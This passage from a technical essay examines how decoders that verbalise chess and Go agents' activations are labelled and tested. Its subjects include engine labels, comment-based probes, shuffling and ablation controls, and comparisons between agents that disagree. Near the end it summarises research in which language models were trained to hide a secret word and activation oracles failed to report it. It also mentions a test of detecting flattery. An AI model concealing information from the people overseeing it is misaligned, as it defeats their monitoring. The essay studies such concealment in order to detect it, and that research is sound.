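| Static, current | 100% | – | 50,000 | 99.97% |
| Dynamic, current | 90% | 10% | 60,000 | 98.97% |
| Static, future | 86% | 14% | 30,000 | 99.97% |
| Dynamic, future | 80% | 20% | 100,000 | 96.07% |

The system was as accurate about where pieces stand after several moves as about where they stand now. Most of its errors came from working out legal moves and attacks in the later position. A program could mark every answer automatically, because each one includes a machine-readable version alongside the English.

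"Future" is slightly misleading here. The question lists the moves, and Leela's activations come only from the current position. The correct answer therefore follows from the board, the listed moves and the rules, regardless of which moves Leela would have predicted. The 96% accuracy on these questions is no evidence that the bridge conveys Leela's look-ahead.

A wrong answer does not show that Leela's activations lack the information. Two versions used the same Leela network, bridge design and training data, but the one built on the language model Qwen3 scored 96.8% on the last stage, while the one built on Gemma3 scored 79.8%. The difference must come from the language models or from how well the bridge worked with them.

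The answers' vocabulary also has to suit the agent. QUEEN's special tokens name pieces and squares from the player's side, as Leela's input does, so the decoder doesn't have to work out who is White. A program can then convert the answer into ordinary chess terms.

### Solved positions and engine evaluations

The rules determine which moves are legal, but finding the good ones usually takes a search. For chess positions with only a few pieces, that search has already been done. An endgame tablebase lists every such position with its result under perfect play, and programs build it by working backwards from all possible checkmates. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with engines, which handle any position but mostly can't guarantee the quality of their moves. Even tablebases need some care with the rules that declare a draw after repeated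 positions or fifty moves without progress. A solver can also search a small Sokoban level completely, trying every sequence of pushes to find whether the level is still solvable and how short the solution can be.

A correct answer about the position may still misdescribe the agent. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a chess position where White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen, but Leela's network doesn't immediately recognise the win without search. A decoder trained on solved positions may well answer that White is winning, which is true but misreports Leela's evaluation.

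Most positions have no complete solution, so their labels have to come from an engine. These labels depend on the engine and how long it searches. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela's full engine on a puzzle that contains a forced checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, the engine had not found the checkmate, and the best move on its list had an estimated 5.9% chance of winning.

The amount of search can vary within one project. Bhaskar and colleagues had Stockfish examine 100,000 positions when filtering training explanations and a million when scoring the finished system. For the version of QUEEN that learned from Stockfish's hand-written rules, they judged the lines of play with 1,000. A move close to the limit of 10 percentage points could be a mistake at one setting and acceptable at another. Labeling a move with the engine and the amount of search would be more accurate than calling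 it "the best move", because the search has not established that it is the best.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) reduces this problem by asking for rough evaluations. The benchmark tests language models that read the position as text, but its questions would suit a decoder too. The model chooses among −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 hundredths of a pawn, from White's point of view. Each position's evaluation, taken from the deepest Stockfish analysis that Lichess has on record, is within 50 of one of these values, and no position contains a forced checkmate. This excludes positions midway between two options, such as those at 300, so a small disagreement between engines will rarely change the right answer.

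Engines also supply principal variations, but these are poor labels for the agent's plan.

### Answers from the agent's own outputs

A program can just as easily turn the outputs of Leela's two heads into questions and answers about the agent. S I and colleagues trained LLAMIA's bridge on such answers, so the correct reply to "top move?" is Leela's choice even when that move is a blunder. The agent's later actions can also serve as labels, as they did for the Sokoban probes.

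These labels are true of the agent by definition, as long as the researchers record which version of the network they ran and whether it used search. But the labels describe only what the agent does and don't explain why it does it.

### One position and eight questions

A position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* shows how answers from these sources can conflict. The relevant pieces are White's queen on h3, bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2, and Black's king on h8, rook on f7, knight on g7 and pawn on h7. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The king can't recapture because the bishop protects the queen, and the rook can't because the knight blocks it.

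Without search, Leela's BT4 network gives the checkmate a probability of 28.8%. It gives the highest probability, 35.8%, to taking the knight with the f6 pawn, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Such errors are rare for BT4, which solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles in a single pass.

| Question | Correct answer | Source | True of | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is on g7? | A black knight | Rules | Position | Exact match |
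| 2. Which black pieces defend h7? | Only the king | Rules | Position | The whole list must match |
| 3. After the pawn takes the knight, what is on f6? | Nothing | Rules | Position | Exact match |
| 4. After the queen takes on h7, is it checkmate? | Yes | Rules | Position | Exact match, with "yes" and "no" equally common in the test |
| 5. Who wins with best play? | White | Complete solution (the mate proves it) | Position | Win, draw or loss |
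| 6. What is the best move? | Queen takes h7 | Engine | Position | Exact match, or any move that loses less than a set amount |
| 7. Which move does Leela's policy head rate highest? | Pawn takes g7 | Agent's output | Agent | Exact match |
| 8. What probability does it give to queen takes h7? | 28.8% | Agent's output | Agent | Distance from the recorded number |

Questions 6 and 7 have different correct answers, but a carelessly written dataset might word both as "What is the best move here?" If all the training answers came from Stockfish, the decoder would learn to name the checkmate, which would mislead a user who took it for Leela's preference. Mixing answers from Stockfish and Leela under the same wording would be worse, because the decoder couldn't tell which one was wanted. The problem could easily go unnoticed, since the two answers agree in most positions where Leela plays well.

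The table leaves out why Leela prefers the pawn capture, which is the question someone would most want to ask. The rules, the engines and the two heads don't supply the answer. Human comments do give reasons for moves, and researchers have also looked for the reasons in the activations.

### Labels from human comments

Wen and colleagues turn comments into multiple-choice questions that a program can grade. The model receives a position, the move just played and four comments by human annotators, and must pick the comment that fits. The wrong options may be random, share a keyword such as "fork" with the right one, come from positions with the same types of pieces, or have a similar overall meaning. A filter keeps only comments whose claims the position supports, so the right answer is true of the position, but the reason it gives still comes from the annotator.

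*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) is the largest attempt to connect comments with a network's activations. The researchers collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms each comment mentions, and trained linear probes to predict these mentions from the activations of two policy networks. One network learned to imitate recorded games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero, learned by reinforcement learning.

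Each probe was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, the probes reached 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone near a corner), 0.86 for "ko" (a situation of repeated capture), 0.73 for "atari" (a threat to capture), and 0.66 for "sente" (having the initiative). The average was 0.70. Go terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 ordinary words chosen for comparison, and the imitation network's activations worked better than those of an untrained copy.

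Tomlin and colleagues made a second set of labels by writing rules to detect four patterns on the board. One pattern, a "wall", is a line of at least four connected stones of one colour. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.98 on the same network. They worked best in the early layers, while probes for the words in comments worked best in later ones. The researchers suggest that the comments correspond to more abstract features of the network.

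That may be right, but the comments are noisy labels. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players can see it, and they discuss things that never happened in the game. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. "Fuseki", which scored 0.84, means the opening, so counting the stones on the board would predict it fairly well. The ordinary word "opponents" reached 0.89, higher than nearly every Go term. A decoder trained on such comments would learn to predict what a reviewer might mention, and it could miss something important in the activations because reviewers seldom mention it.

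The rules also have gaps. Tomlin and colleagues define an eye as an empty area completely surrounded by stones of one colour. This definition misses eyes that contain dead enemy stones, which the opponent can no longer save. They didn't attempt rules for vaguer terms such as "sente" and "influence".

Whether a group of stones is alive or dead is one of the most useful questions about a Go position, but no simple rule can answer it. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured, but working out whether a group can still make two eyes may require reading many moves ahead, and the result can depend on stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo's ownership map predicts who will own each point, but in some positions it is badly wrong. Dataset builders could use the map to answer questions about which player KataGo predicts will own a corner, but they would need another source to establish which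 player actually will own it.

### Putting names to Leela's features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* comes closest to supplying labels for what the agent represents. The researchers trained simplified replacements for the parts of each BT4 layer. Each replacement has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any square, so the researchers could study them individually. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, named it, and wrote a rule for it that a program could check. They count a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeds 10% of its maximum.

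Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the feature is active. The table gives a selection.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The landing square of Leela's top move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
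| A square that an opponent's rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

The names are very accurate for simple features and less accurate for tactical ones. The researchers attribute low recall to feature splitting, where several features each cover part of what one rule describes. Precision also has to be judged against how common the property is. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature unrelated to colour would reach about 50% precision on the last rule. Mating threats are rare, so 67% precision on that rule is well above chance.

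If a program used these features to label training data, its positive labels would be more reliable than its negative ones. When the rook feature is active on a square, Leela very probably represents that a rook covers that square. But Leela may represent the same fact through another feature while the rook feature is inactive, and this should happen often because the rook feature's recall is 23.8%.

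In the mate-in-one position, the rook feature is active on g7, where the knight stands, and not on h7. This matches the position, because the knight blocks the rook. When the researchers copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. They also found three features that carry information from the bishop on d3 to h7. Cutting that connection lowered the probability to 23.35%, and a stronger edit to the same features lowered it to 0.7%. Leela's choice in this position therefore depends on the bishop's support and on whether the rook defends h7.

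The most surprising influence came from White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When the researchers switched off the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%, almost as high as when they removed the pawn from the board (91.7%). They conclude that Leela overestimates how much it needs to defend while the pawn is there and therefore rates a cautious move above the checkmate.

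The pawn feature's effect is clear, but the explanation for it has much weaker support. Part of the proposed explanation is that switching off the pawn feature weakens a second feature, linked to whether the queen is protected in an exchange, and that this makes a queen move more likely. But suppressing the second feature directly raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.62 points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature. A decoder trained to answer "because Leela is too concerned with defence" would be repeating the researchers' interpretation of a single position.

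This approach also takes a lot of human work. The researchers report that language models still struggle to name features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. Their table of tested rules covers 21 of roughly 490,000 features.

### Splitting and scoring the test

Even with correct labels, test scores can be misleading if the test contains positions from the training data, because a decoder could answer questions about them from memory. Such overlap happens easily because games share openings. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of their test positions also appeared in their largest training set, mostly from the first moves of a game. In the later rounds of QUEEN's training, Bhaskar and colleagues removed all positions that occur in their two test sets and took at most six positions from any one human game.

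Removing exact copies may not be enough, since consecutive positions in a game differ by one move and have mostly the same answers. It is safer to put each game entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Leela's input scheme creates another kind of duplicate. It describes every board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped give the network the same input, even though their chess notation differs.

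Skewed answers are another problem. Hardly any position in a real game is checkmate, so a decoder that always answers "no" when asked whether a position is checkmate would score almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues avoid this by including 100 positions for each of five possible evaluations, so that guessing scores 20%. The best model they tested in 2025 reached only 40% on these questions, compared with 97% on questions about the rules. The wording of a question can also give away an answer. For example, if a program generates questions about how to get out of check only when the king is in check, the question reveals that the king is in check.

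For questions with several correct items, such as "list all legal moves", Wen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the whole set matches. This prevents a model from scoring well by listing every plausible move, but an answer that misses one of thirty moves scores zero, the same as a random list. The F1 score that Bush and colleagues used for their probes would give partial credit.

A model can also get a hard question wrong because it misreads the board. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, the models' overall scores improved considerably, so many of the earlier mistakes must have come from misreading. A decoder could fail in the same way if its bridge loses information about a piece. Asking easy questions about the same positions, such as what is on g7, would help separate these failures from errors about tactics or the agent.

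## Does the decoder read the agent's activations or use its own knowledge of the game?

A decoder can answer correctly without reading from the activations how the agent chose its move. It may guess, ignoring the activations and giving whatever answer is usual in the game. Or it may re-analyse the position by recovering the board from the activations and working out the answer with its own knowledge of chess.

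Suppose a researcher tests a decoder on mate-in-one puzzles by asking it which move Leela's BT4 network rates highest. BT4 rates the checkmate highest in 99.6% of these puzzles, so a decoder that recovers the board, finds the checkmate itself and gives that as its answer would score about 99.6%. It would be wrong only in the few positions where BT4 rates another move highest, such as the one where it favors capturing a knight with a pawn, and those are the positions where someone would most want to know what Leela was doing.

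### Why high accuracy rules out neither shortcut

A decoder can score well by guessing the most common answers when some are much more common than others. Karvonen's chess probe got much of its accuracy this way, as its score on an untrained network showed. Activation Oracles can also favor one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the language model Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content.

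Accuracy can also hide a real signal. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the oracle's answers were only 50% accurate. But the area under the ROC curve was 0.83 when the score was based on the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" instead of its answers. The probabilities contained information about the right answer that didn't show in the replies because the oracle was biased.

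Re-analysis requires a decoder that can recover the board and play reasonably well. QUEEN's bridge conveys the board almost perfectly, and a decoder can play well without Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro without access to Leela's activations, and the models made no mistake on the first move in 81.9% and 82.5% of 1,000 tactical puzzles, respectively. A decoder could get a similar score from the board alone, and this problem will grow as language models get better at chess.

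### Which controls expose which shortcut

A control repeats the test after changing something that should affect the score if the decoder reads the agent's activations. If the score barely changes, the original result was not evidence that the decoder reads them.

| Control | What changes | Exposes guessing? | Exposes re-analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activations | The decoder receives only the question | Yes | No |
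| Shuffled or swapped activations | The activations come from another position | Yes | No |
| Plain board encoder | The decoder receives the board but nothing from the agent | Yes | Yes, if the encoder preserves the whole board |
| Untrained or weaker agent | The activations contain the board but less knowledge of the game | Yes | Yes, if the board is equally easy to recover |
| Limited decoder capacity | A much smaller network answers the questions | No | Yes, if it is too small to analyse the game |
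| Edited activations | The researcher changes the agent's preferred move from inside | Yes | Only if the edit doesn't work by changing the board |
| Agents that disagree | Two agents receive the same position but prefer different moves | Yes | Yes |

### Removing or mixing up the activations

The simplest control is to ask the decoder the same questions without any activations, which measures how well it scores by guessing. Swapping in activations from a different position is a little more informative, because the researcher can also check whether the decoder's answers fit that position. But a decoder that gets only the board from the activations, then analyses it using its own knowledge of the game, passes both tests. Its score falls without activations because it has no board to analyse, and with swapped activations because it analyses the wrong board.

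S I and colleagues trained a version of LLAMIA's language model, Qwen3, on the same tasks without Leela. Their example prompts contain the position in standard chess notation, so this version apparently still received the board as text. If so, its scores combine guessing with Qwen3's own analysis. The table compares it with the other versions, all with 14 billion parameters, on the same measures as the earlier comparison with GPT-5.1. The figures for the full system come from the paper's summary.

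| What Qwen3 receives besides the task | Ordinary human moves | Unusual human moves | Puzzle difficulty | Puzzle interest | Move explanation | Game commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 19% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| 32 vectors from ChessCLIP, a board encoder | 39% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 23.1 | 0.29 |
| Leela's output as text (LLAMIA-Verb) | 45% | 39% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 33.2 | 0.40 |
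| Text and 32 vectors, 8 of them swapped | 50% | – | 0.63 | 0.38 | – | 0.63 |
| 32 vectors from Leela, no text | 53% | 48% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 45.2 | 0.73 |
| Text and 32 vectors (LLAMIA) | 53% | 49% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 45.8 | 0.75 |

The version without Leela did much worse on every task, so guessing and Qwen3's own chess analysis can't explain most of LLAMIA's performance. This is good evidence that LLAMIA uses information from Leela, but not that it can describe Leela.

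In the shuffling control, the researchers replaced 4 or 8 of the 32 vectors with the corresponding vectors from other, randomly chosen examples and retrained the system each time. The score for puzzle interest fell from 0.52 to 0.46 with 4 vectors replaced and to 0.38 with 8. Predictions of ordinary human moves barely got worse, presumably because Leela's text still listed its top moves. Qwen3 received 32 vectors throughout, so the extra space they provide can't explain LLAMIA's advantage. A version with only 16 vectors had done nearly as well as the full system, which suggests that the swapped vectors hurt performance by giving Qwen3 wrong information, not just by removing useful information.

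S I and colleagues describe the result as a collapse towards the text-only system. But with 8 vectors swapped, the score for puzzle interest was still almost five times that of LLAMIA-Verb. They report no test with all 32 vectors swapped, and retraining may have let each version adapt to the false vectors. A stricter test would swap every vector in the finished system without further training, then examine its description of the position.

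Removing Leela's text made almost no difference, so the vectors contain nearly all the useful information in the text. The researchers kept the text, however, because Qwen3 occasionally lost track of the board without it. The vectors may therefore convey Leela's evaluation of a position better than they convey where the pieces are.

### Supplying the board without the agent

If a decoder only re-analyses the position, it should do just as well with any complete description of the board. LLAMIA tested this with ChessCLIP, which filled the same 32 places in Qwen3's input with vectors from an encoder that represents chess boards but supplies none of Leela's policy or value information. ChessCLIP scored well below LLAMIA on all six tasks, and on the puzzle tasks its scores were only slightly better than those with no vectors. S I and colleagues conclude that LLAMIA benefits specifically from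 the agent's internal state.

That conclusion depends on how much information about the board ChessCLIP's vectors preserve. If they don't clearly distinguish a bishop on d3 from one on e2, Qwen3 can't re-analyse the position properly, and the comparison exaggerates Leela's contribution. The researchers could have checked this by asking both versions what is on each square, but they report no such test.

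The control for QUEEN avoids this problem by replacing Leela with a written list of every piece and its square, which the language model read without a bridge. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the model the same training on questions about the board, then trained it on the example explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tactical puzzles, 73.9% of first moves were without a mistake with Leela, compared with 9.7% with the list. Playing strength fell from 1782 to 514, which is also the rating the paper gives a model that lost all its games.

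Between the board questions and this test, the decoder was trained on only 8,402 examples of explanations. These could hardly have taught a small language model to play well, so the version with Leela must have gotten most of its skill from Leela's activations. Another version, which kept Leela but skipped the board questions, scored 1.3%. So a decoder can also fail when all the information is available, because its bridge hasn't learned to read it.

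The 9.7% is nevertheless a low baseline for a language model given the board as text. C1-4B, a chess-trained model of similar size, reached 43.2% on the same puzzles. Removing Leela also removed the bridge, which holds nearly all the parameters normally trained on the board questions, so the text version may have had much less capacity to learn. A fairer comparison would give the text version as many trainable parameters as the bridge has.

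More importantly, Bhaskar and colleagues ran the test before the seven rounds of search and rewriting, because generating the data for those rounds is expensive. The rounds trained the bridge and the language model on more than a million further explanations. Some of the gain in playing strength may come from reading Leela better, and some from chess knowledge that the language model now stores itself. Nobody has tested how well the finished system plays from a written board, or from the activations of a weaker network. The ablation therefore shows that an early version of QUEEN relied on Leela, but not how much the finished system does.

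Another way to separate the board from the agent's knowledge of the game is to use a weaker or untrained agent. S I and colleagues tried five Leela networks in LLAMIA, rated from about 2000 to about 2810 without search, and trained a new bridge for each. From the weakest network to the strongest, the share of human moves predicted rose from 44% to 56% and the commentary score rose from 0.52 to 0.75. If the board was equally easy to recover from each network, a system that needed only the board should have gained nothing from a stronger one.

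But several things changed along with playing strength. The networks differed in size and architecture, and the text given to Qwen3 presumably came from the weaker network as well. The paper also states that stronger networks always did better, but its scores for puzzle interest contradict this, with 0.55 for the T80 network and 0.52 for the much stronger BT4. A network with random weights would have been a cleaner control, since it passes on traces of the board but has learned nothing about chess. The paper does not report testing one.

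### How much could the decoder work out by itself?

A decoder with billions of parameters can do a lot of computation after it receives the activations. If a very small network can answer the same question from the same activations, the answer was probably already in them, because the small network couldn't have analysed the position itself. If only the large decoder succeeds, the agent may represent the answer in a complicated form, or the decoder may have worked it out itself.

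For LLAMIA's version of this test, S I and colleagues trained a two-layer probe with about 0.7 million parameters on BT4's layer 14. The probe predicted 14% of ordinary human moves, and its rank correlations were 0.15 for puzzle difficulty and −0.07 for puzzle interest. They infer that Leela's activations can't be translated directly into these human judgements. If that were right, most of LLAMIA's performance on these tasks would come from Qwen3.

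But 14% is implausibly low. Stockfish, which isn't designed to play like a person, chose the same move as the human player in 39% of positions on this benchmark. A probe that only identified Leela's top move should come close to that figure. Yet even a probe trained on BT4's output heads, where the top move is easy to find, matched only 13% of human moves. Other probes on layer 14 usually found the best move two half-moves ahead, so the activations contained detailed information about moves. The small probe's low score is probably due to how the researchers trained or scored it, so it shows little about how much of LLAMIA's performance comes from Qwen3.

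QUEEN's bridge, like its language model, could analyse a position itself, because it has nearly twice as many parameters as the Leela network it reads. Keeping the language model fixed during the first stage of training therefore doesn't rule out re-analysis.

Probes need a capacity control too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved step by step through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They used probes on its activations to recover plans several steps long and a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They report that the agent encodes this map non-linearly, so a weighted sum of the activations isn't enough to read it.

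A more powerful probe could find such a map in the activations, but a large enough one might also build the map itself. The agent's prompt shows the whole maze, with one token for each square, and the probe could use traces of those tokens that remain in the activations. A still larger probe might find the route to the goal. The control, as with Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe in Othello, is to train a probe of the same size on the raw maze, or on the activations of a network with random weights, and to count only the accuracy above that baseline.

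Another check is whether the probe predicts the agent's mistakes. In mazes with a useless key, 75% of the steps that Arghal and colleagues classed as non-optimal led towards the key. A probe that reads the agent's plan should predict at least some of these detours, whereas one that solves the maze itself would predict the direct route.

On a set of difficult tasks with known answers, Bauer and colleagues trained Activation Oracles that matched linear probes fairly consistently but never did significantly better, despite their extra capacity. Someone with a single, well-defined question may as well train a probe, which is simpler and less able to compute the answer itself.

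### Editing the activations

A researcher can also change the agent's preferred move and check whether the decoder's report changes to match. In the mate-in-one position, switching off BT4's feature for the pawn on g2 changed its preferred move from the pawn capture to the checkmate. A decoder that reads BT4's preference should name the pawn capture before the edit and the checkmate after it, while one that analyses the position itself would name the checkmate both times, since the pawn on g2 has no effect on the checkmate.

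The edit has to change the agent's preference without changing the right answer about the position, and the decoder has to receive activations from layers after the edit. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board, the legal moves changed too. A decoder that re-analyses the position would recover the altered board, work out the new legal moves from its own knowledge of the game and pass the test.

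A decoder can fail such a test without taking shortcuts, because an edit can produce activations unlike any in its training data, and the decoder may be unable to interpret them. Before blaming shortcuts, the researcher should check that the decoder can still answer easy questions about the board. The papers on LLAMIA and QUEEN report no tests of this kind.

### Two agents that disagree about the same position

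The most direct way to detect re-analysis is to keep the board the same and change the agent. Suppose two Leela networks, A and B, are about equally strong but come from separate training runs. Each needs its own bridge into the same language model. For every test position, the researcher supplies A's activations and asks which move this agent rates highest, then repeats the question with B's activations. The correct answer for each network comes from its own policy head.

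In an invented example, agents A and B prefer the same move in 800 of 1,000 test positions and different moves in the other 200. One decoder reads the agents' preferences from their activations, with some errors. The other recovers the board position and uses its own knowledge of the game to choose a move, so it gives the same answer for both agents.

| Invented results | Decoder that reads | Decoder that re-analyses |
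|---|---|---|
| Correct where the agents agree (of 800) | 720 | 760 |
| Correct about A where they disagree (of 200) | 160 | 120 |
| Correct about B where they disagree (of 200) | 160 | 50 |
| Correct about both where they disagree (of 200) | at least 120 | 0 |
| Accuracy for A over all positions | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy for B over all positions | 88% | 81% |

A researcher who tested only with agent A would find no difference between the decoders. The difference appears in the 200 positions where the two agents prefer different moves. The decoder that uses its own knowledge of the game gives the same answer for both agents, so it can't be right about both in any of these positions. The decoder that reads the activations is right about both in at least 120 of them, because its 40 errors about A and 40 about B can affect at most 80.

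A decoder could still give the right answer by learning each agent's style. If B likes captures, the decoder might recognise B's activations, recover the board and name the most likely capture. To measure how well this works, the researcher can train a separate model on only the written board and the agent's name. If that model were right about both agents in 70 of the 200 positions, the decoder would have to be right about both in clearly more than 70 to show that it reads what the agent computed in each position.

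The puzzles in Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead study, which one Leela network solves and a smaller one doesn't, are suitable for this test. A strong decoder could often name the stronger network's move by solving the puzzle itself, so its answers about the weaker network would be more informative. Positions where a single agent is confidently wrong serve a similar purpose.

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared QUEEN's moves with those of its Leela network to check that QUEEN doesn't simply copy them. They chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves came within 3% of the best expected chance of winning, so the choice among them was partly a matter of preference. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of these positions. In 39.1% it chose a different move from the top five, and in 14.7% it chose a move outside the top five.

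The researchers take the disagreement in 53.8% of positions as a sign of independence. For anyone who wants to read Leela, it is a warning, because in more than half of these positions QUEEN would be explaining a move that Leela did not prefer. (The figure would presumably be lower in positions with only one good move.)

The test also can't show how much QUEEN relies on Leela. Picking at random among five equally good moves would match Leela's choice 20% of the time, and two strong players may agree more often than that without any connection between them. Even complete agreement would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, since QUEEN could read off Leela's move and make up the reason. The same positions would be more useful if researchers trained QUEEN to name Leela's preferred move, because it is hard to find that move by re-analyzing the position when several moves are equally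 good.

### Lessons from Activation Oracles

Activation Oracles can do something similar to re-analysis, called text inversion, in which they reconstruct the text and answer from that. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the training questions. A separate language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older questions with these raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Further changes raised it to 0.435.

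One of their tests gives the oracle activations from the same words preceded by different text, and checks whether its answers differ. This resembles the comparison of two chess agents, because the visible input is the same and only the computation differs. The oracles improved considerably on this test, which is some evidence that they read more from the activations than the words themselves.

Other evidence is mixed. When asked why a target model was about to revise its reasoning, an earlier oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5. The target model scored lower when it answered the same question from the full text, but it had no special training for the task. Early in the project, the researchers also trained a model on the oracle's objective using text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain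 to be strong evidence.

Even a reliable result of that kind would be hard to interpret, because the oracle is a copy of the target and, given the text, may recompute much of what the target computed. The comparison is cleaner in chess, because a language model that receives a written board can't run Leela's computation. If that model does as well as a decoder that receives Leela's activations, the decoder probably isn't using anything specific to Leela.

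Decoders also commonly hallucinate, stating false details. Bauer and colleagues raised a combined score for avoiding such errors from 68.8% to 84.6% through successive changes to the training. Supplying activations from more tokens also helped. Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. When asked to name a secret word, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. In cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but these were only 19.4% of all cases.

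Repeating the question would not reveal whether a chess decoder is analyzing the position itself instead of reading Leela's activations. A decoder that always finds the checkmate itself would give the same answer ten times, even if Leela had preferred another move. Vague answers can also go undetected, because a statement like "White has pressure on the kingside" is true of so many positions. The oracles' score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is again chance, so most of that problem remains.

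A decoder can also leave out information it has received. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. Oracles named a copy's secret in only 35% of cases when they had been trained on that same copy, compared with 71% when they had been trained on a copy with a different secret and 94% when they had been trained on the original Qwen3-8B.

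When the oracle didn't name the word, linear probes could still decode it from the oracle's activations, so the oracle had received the information but failed to put it into words. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that an oracle learns its own habits of reporting, including what to omit.

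One plausible reason is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training and so rarely helped it distinguish between answers. The same could happen to a decoder trained on a single Leela network. If that network consistently overestimates the need for defence, the decoder may learn to ignore this tendency and never mention it. A researcher could check by training probes for the tendency on both Leela's activations and the decoder's. If both probes find it but the decoder denies it when asked, the denial is a result of the decoder's training, not of what Leela computed.

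## What would count as a correct answer about the agent's plan?

Testing a decoder on two agents that disagree works because the correct answer about each agent's preferred move can be read from its policy head. No head outputs a plan, and a position from Sandmann and colleagues shows why that matters. White's rook on g3 stands between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. If the rook captures on g7, it gives check and opens the line between the queens. Black has to answer the check, and White then takes the queen.

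The position and the rules determine where the rook is and which squares it can reach, whoever plays White, but not what White intends to do with it. One agent might capture on g7 because it represents the queen capture that follows, another because it favours checks, and a third might leave the rook where it is. Labelling the plan correctly requires finding the sequence of later moves in the activations and showing that it affects the agent's choice, which can't be done from the board alone.

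Leela's network, run without search, plays the king to f1. It gives that move a probability of 53.0% and the rook capture 31.6%. According to Stockfish, White is about six pawns ahead after the capture and about two and a half pawns behind after the king move.

### Five candidate labels

The easiest label to collect is the engine's principal variation, which here is the rook capture, Black's recapture and the queen capture. A decoder that learned to give this line as Leela's plan would report that Leela is about to win the queen, when Leela is about to move its king. Keeping only positions where Leela plays the engine's first move would remove this error. The label would still often include moves that Leela may not have represented, since Cruz found that probes do poorly on the last move of a seven-move line.

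Another option is to use what the agent later does as the label, as Bush and colleagues did for their Sokoban data. But agents change their plans. In one example from Bush and colleagues, DRC first plans to push a box to one target and then switches to another. A decoder that reads the activations from before the switch should name the first target, but training would penalise that answer because the label names the second. In chess, the opponent's replies also affect which moves the agent gets to play. Leela also passes no activations from one turn to the next. It computes each move afresh from the current position and the seven before it, so it may well play a move that it hadn't represented a turn earlier.

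A researcher could also generate a line without an opponent by playing Leela's top move and a likely reply, giving Leela the new position, and repeating. The line records what Leela would do in each position once it got there, so it has the same flaw as letting LLAMIA run Leela again on later positions. An agent that sacrifices its knight on g6 out of habit could still find the rook's checkmate when it is one move away, and the label would include a plan the agent never had.

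An agent that searches leaves a record of the lines it examined. Leela's search adds positions to a tree one at a time. At every position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of this expression:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result so far after move a in position s, P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for that move, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves b in that position, and c is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore favors a move if its results are good, or if the policy head gives it a high probability and it has few visits.

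The most visited line is a reasonable answer to what the whole engine plans, but it reflects many later passes through the network, so it can misdescribe the activations from the first pass. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on thousands of puzzles that the network gets wrong, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average. A decoder trained on the tree to read the first pass would regularly output a move the network had not chosen. The tree is also a doubtful label for what the agent "considered", because in training games the search adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities for the first move and may visit some moves because of it.

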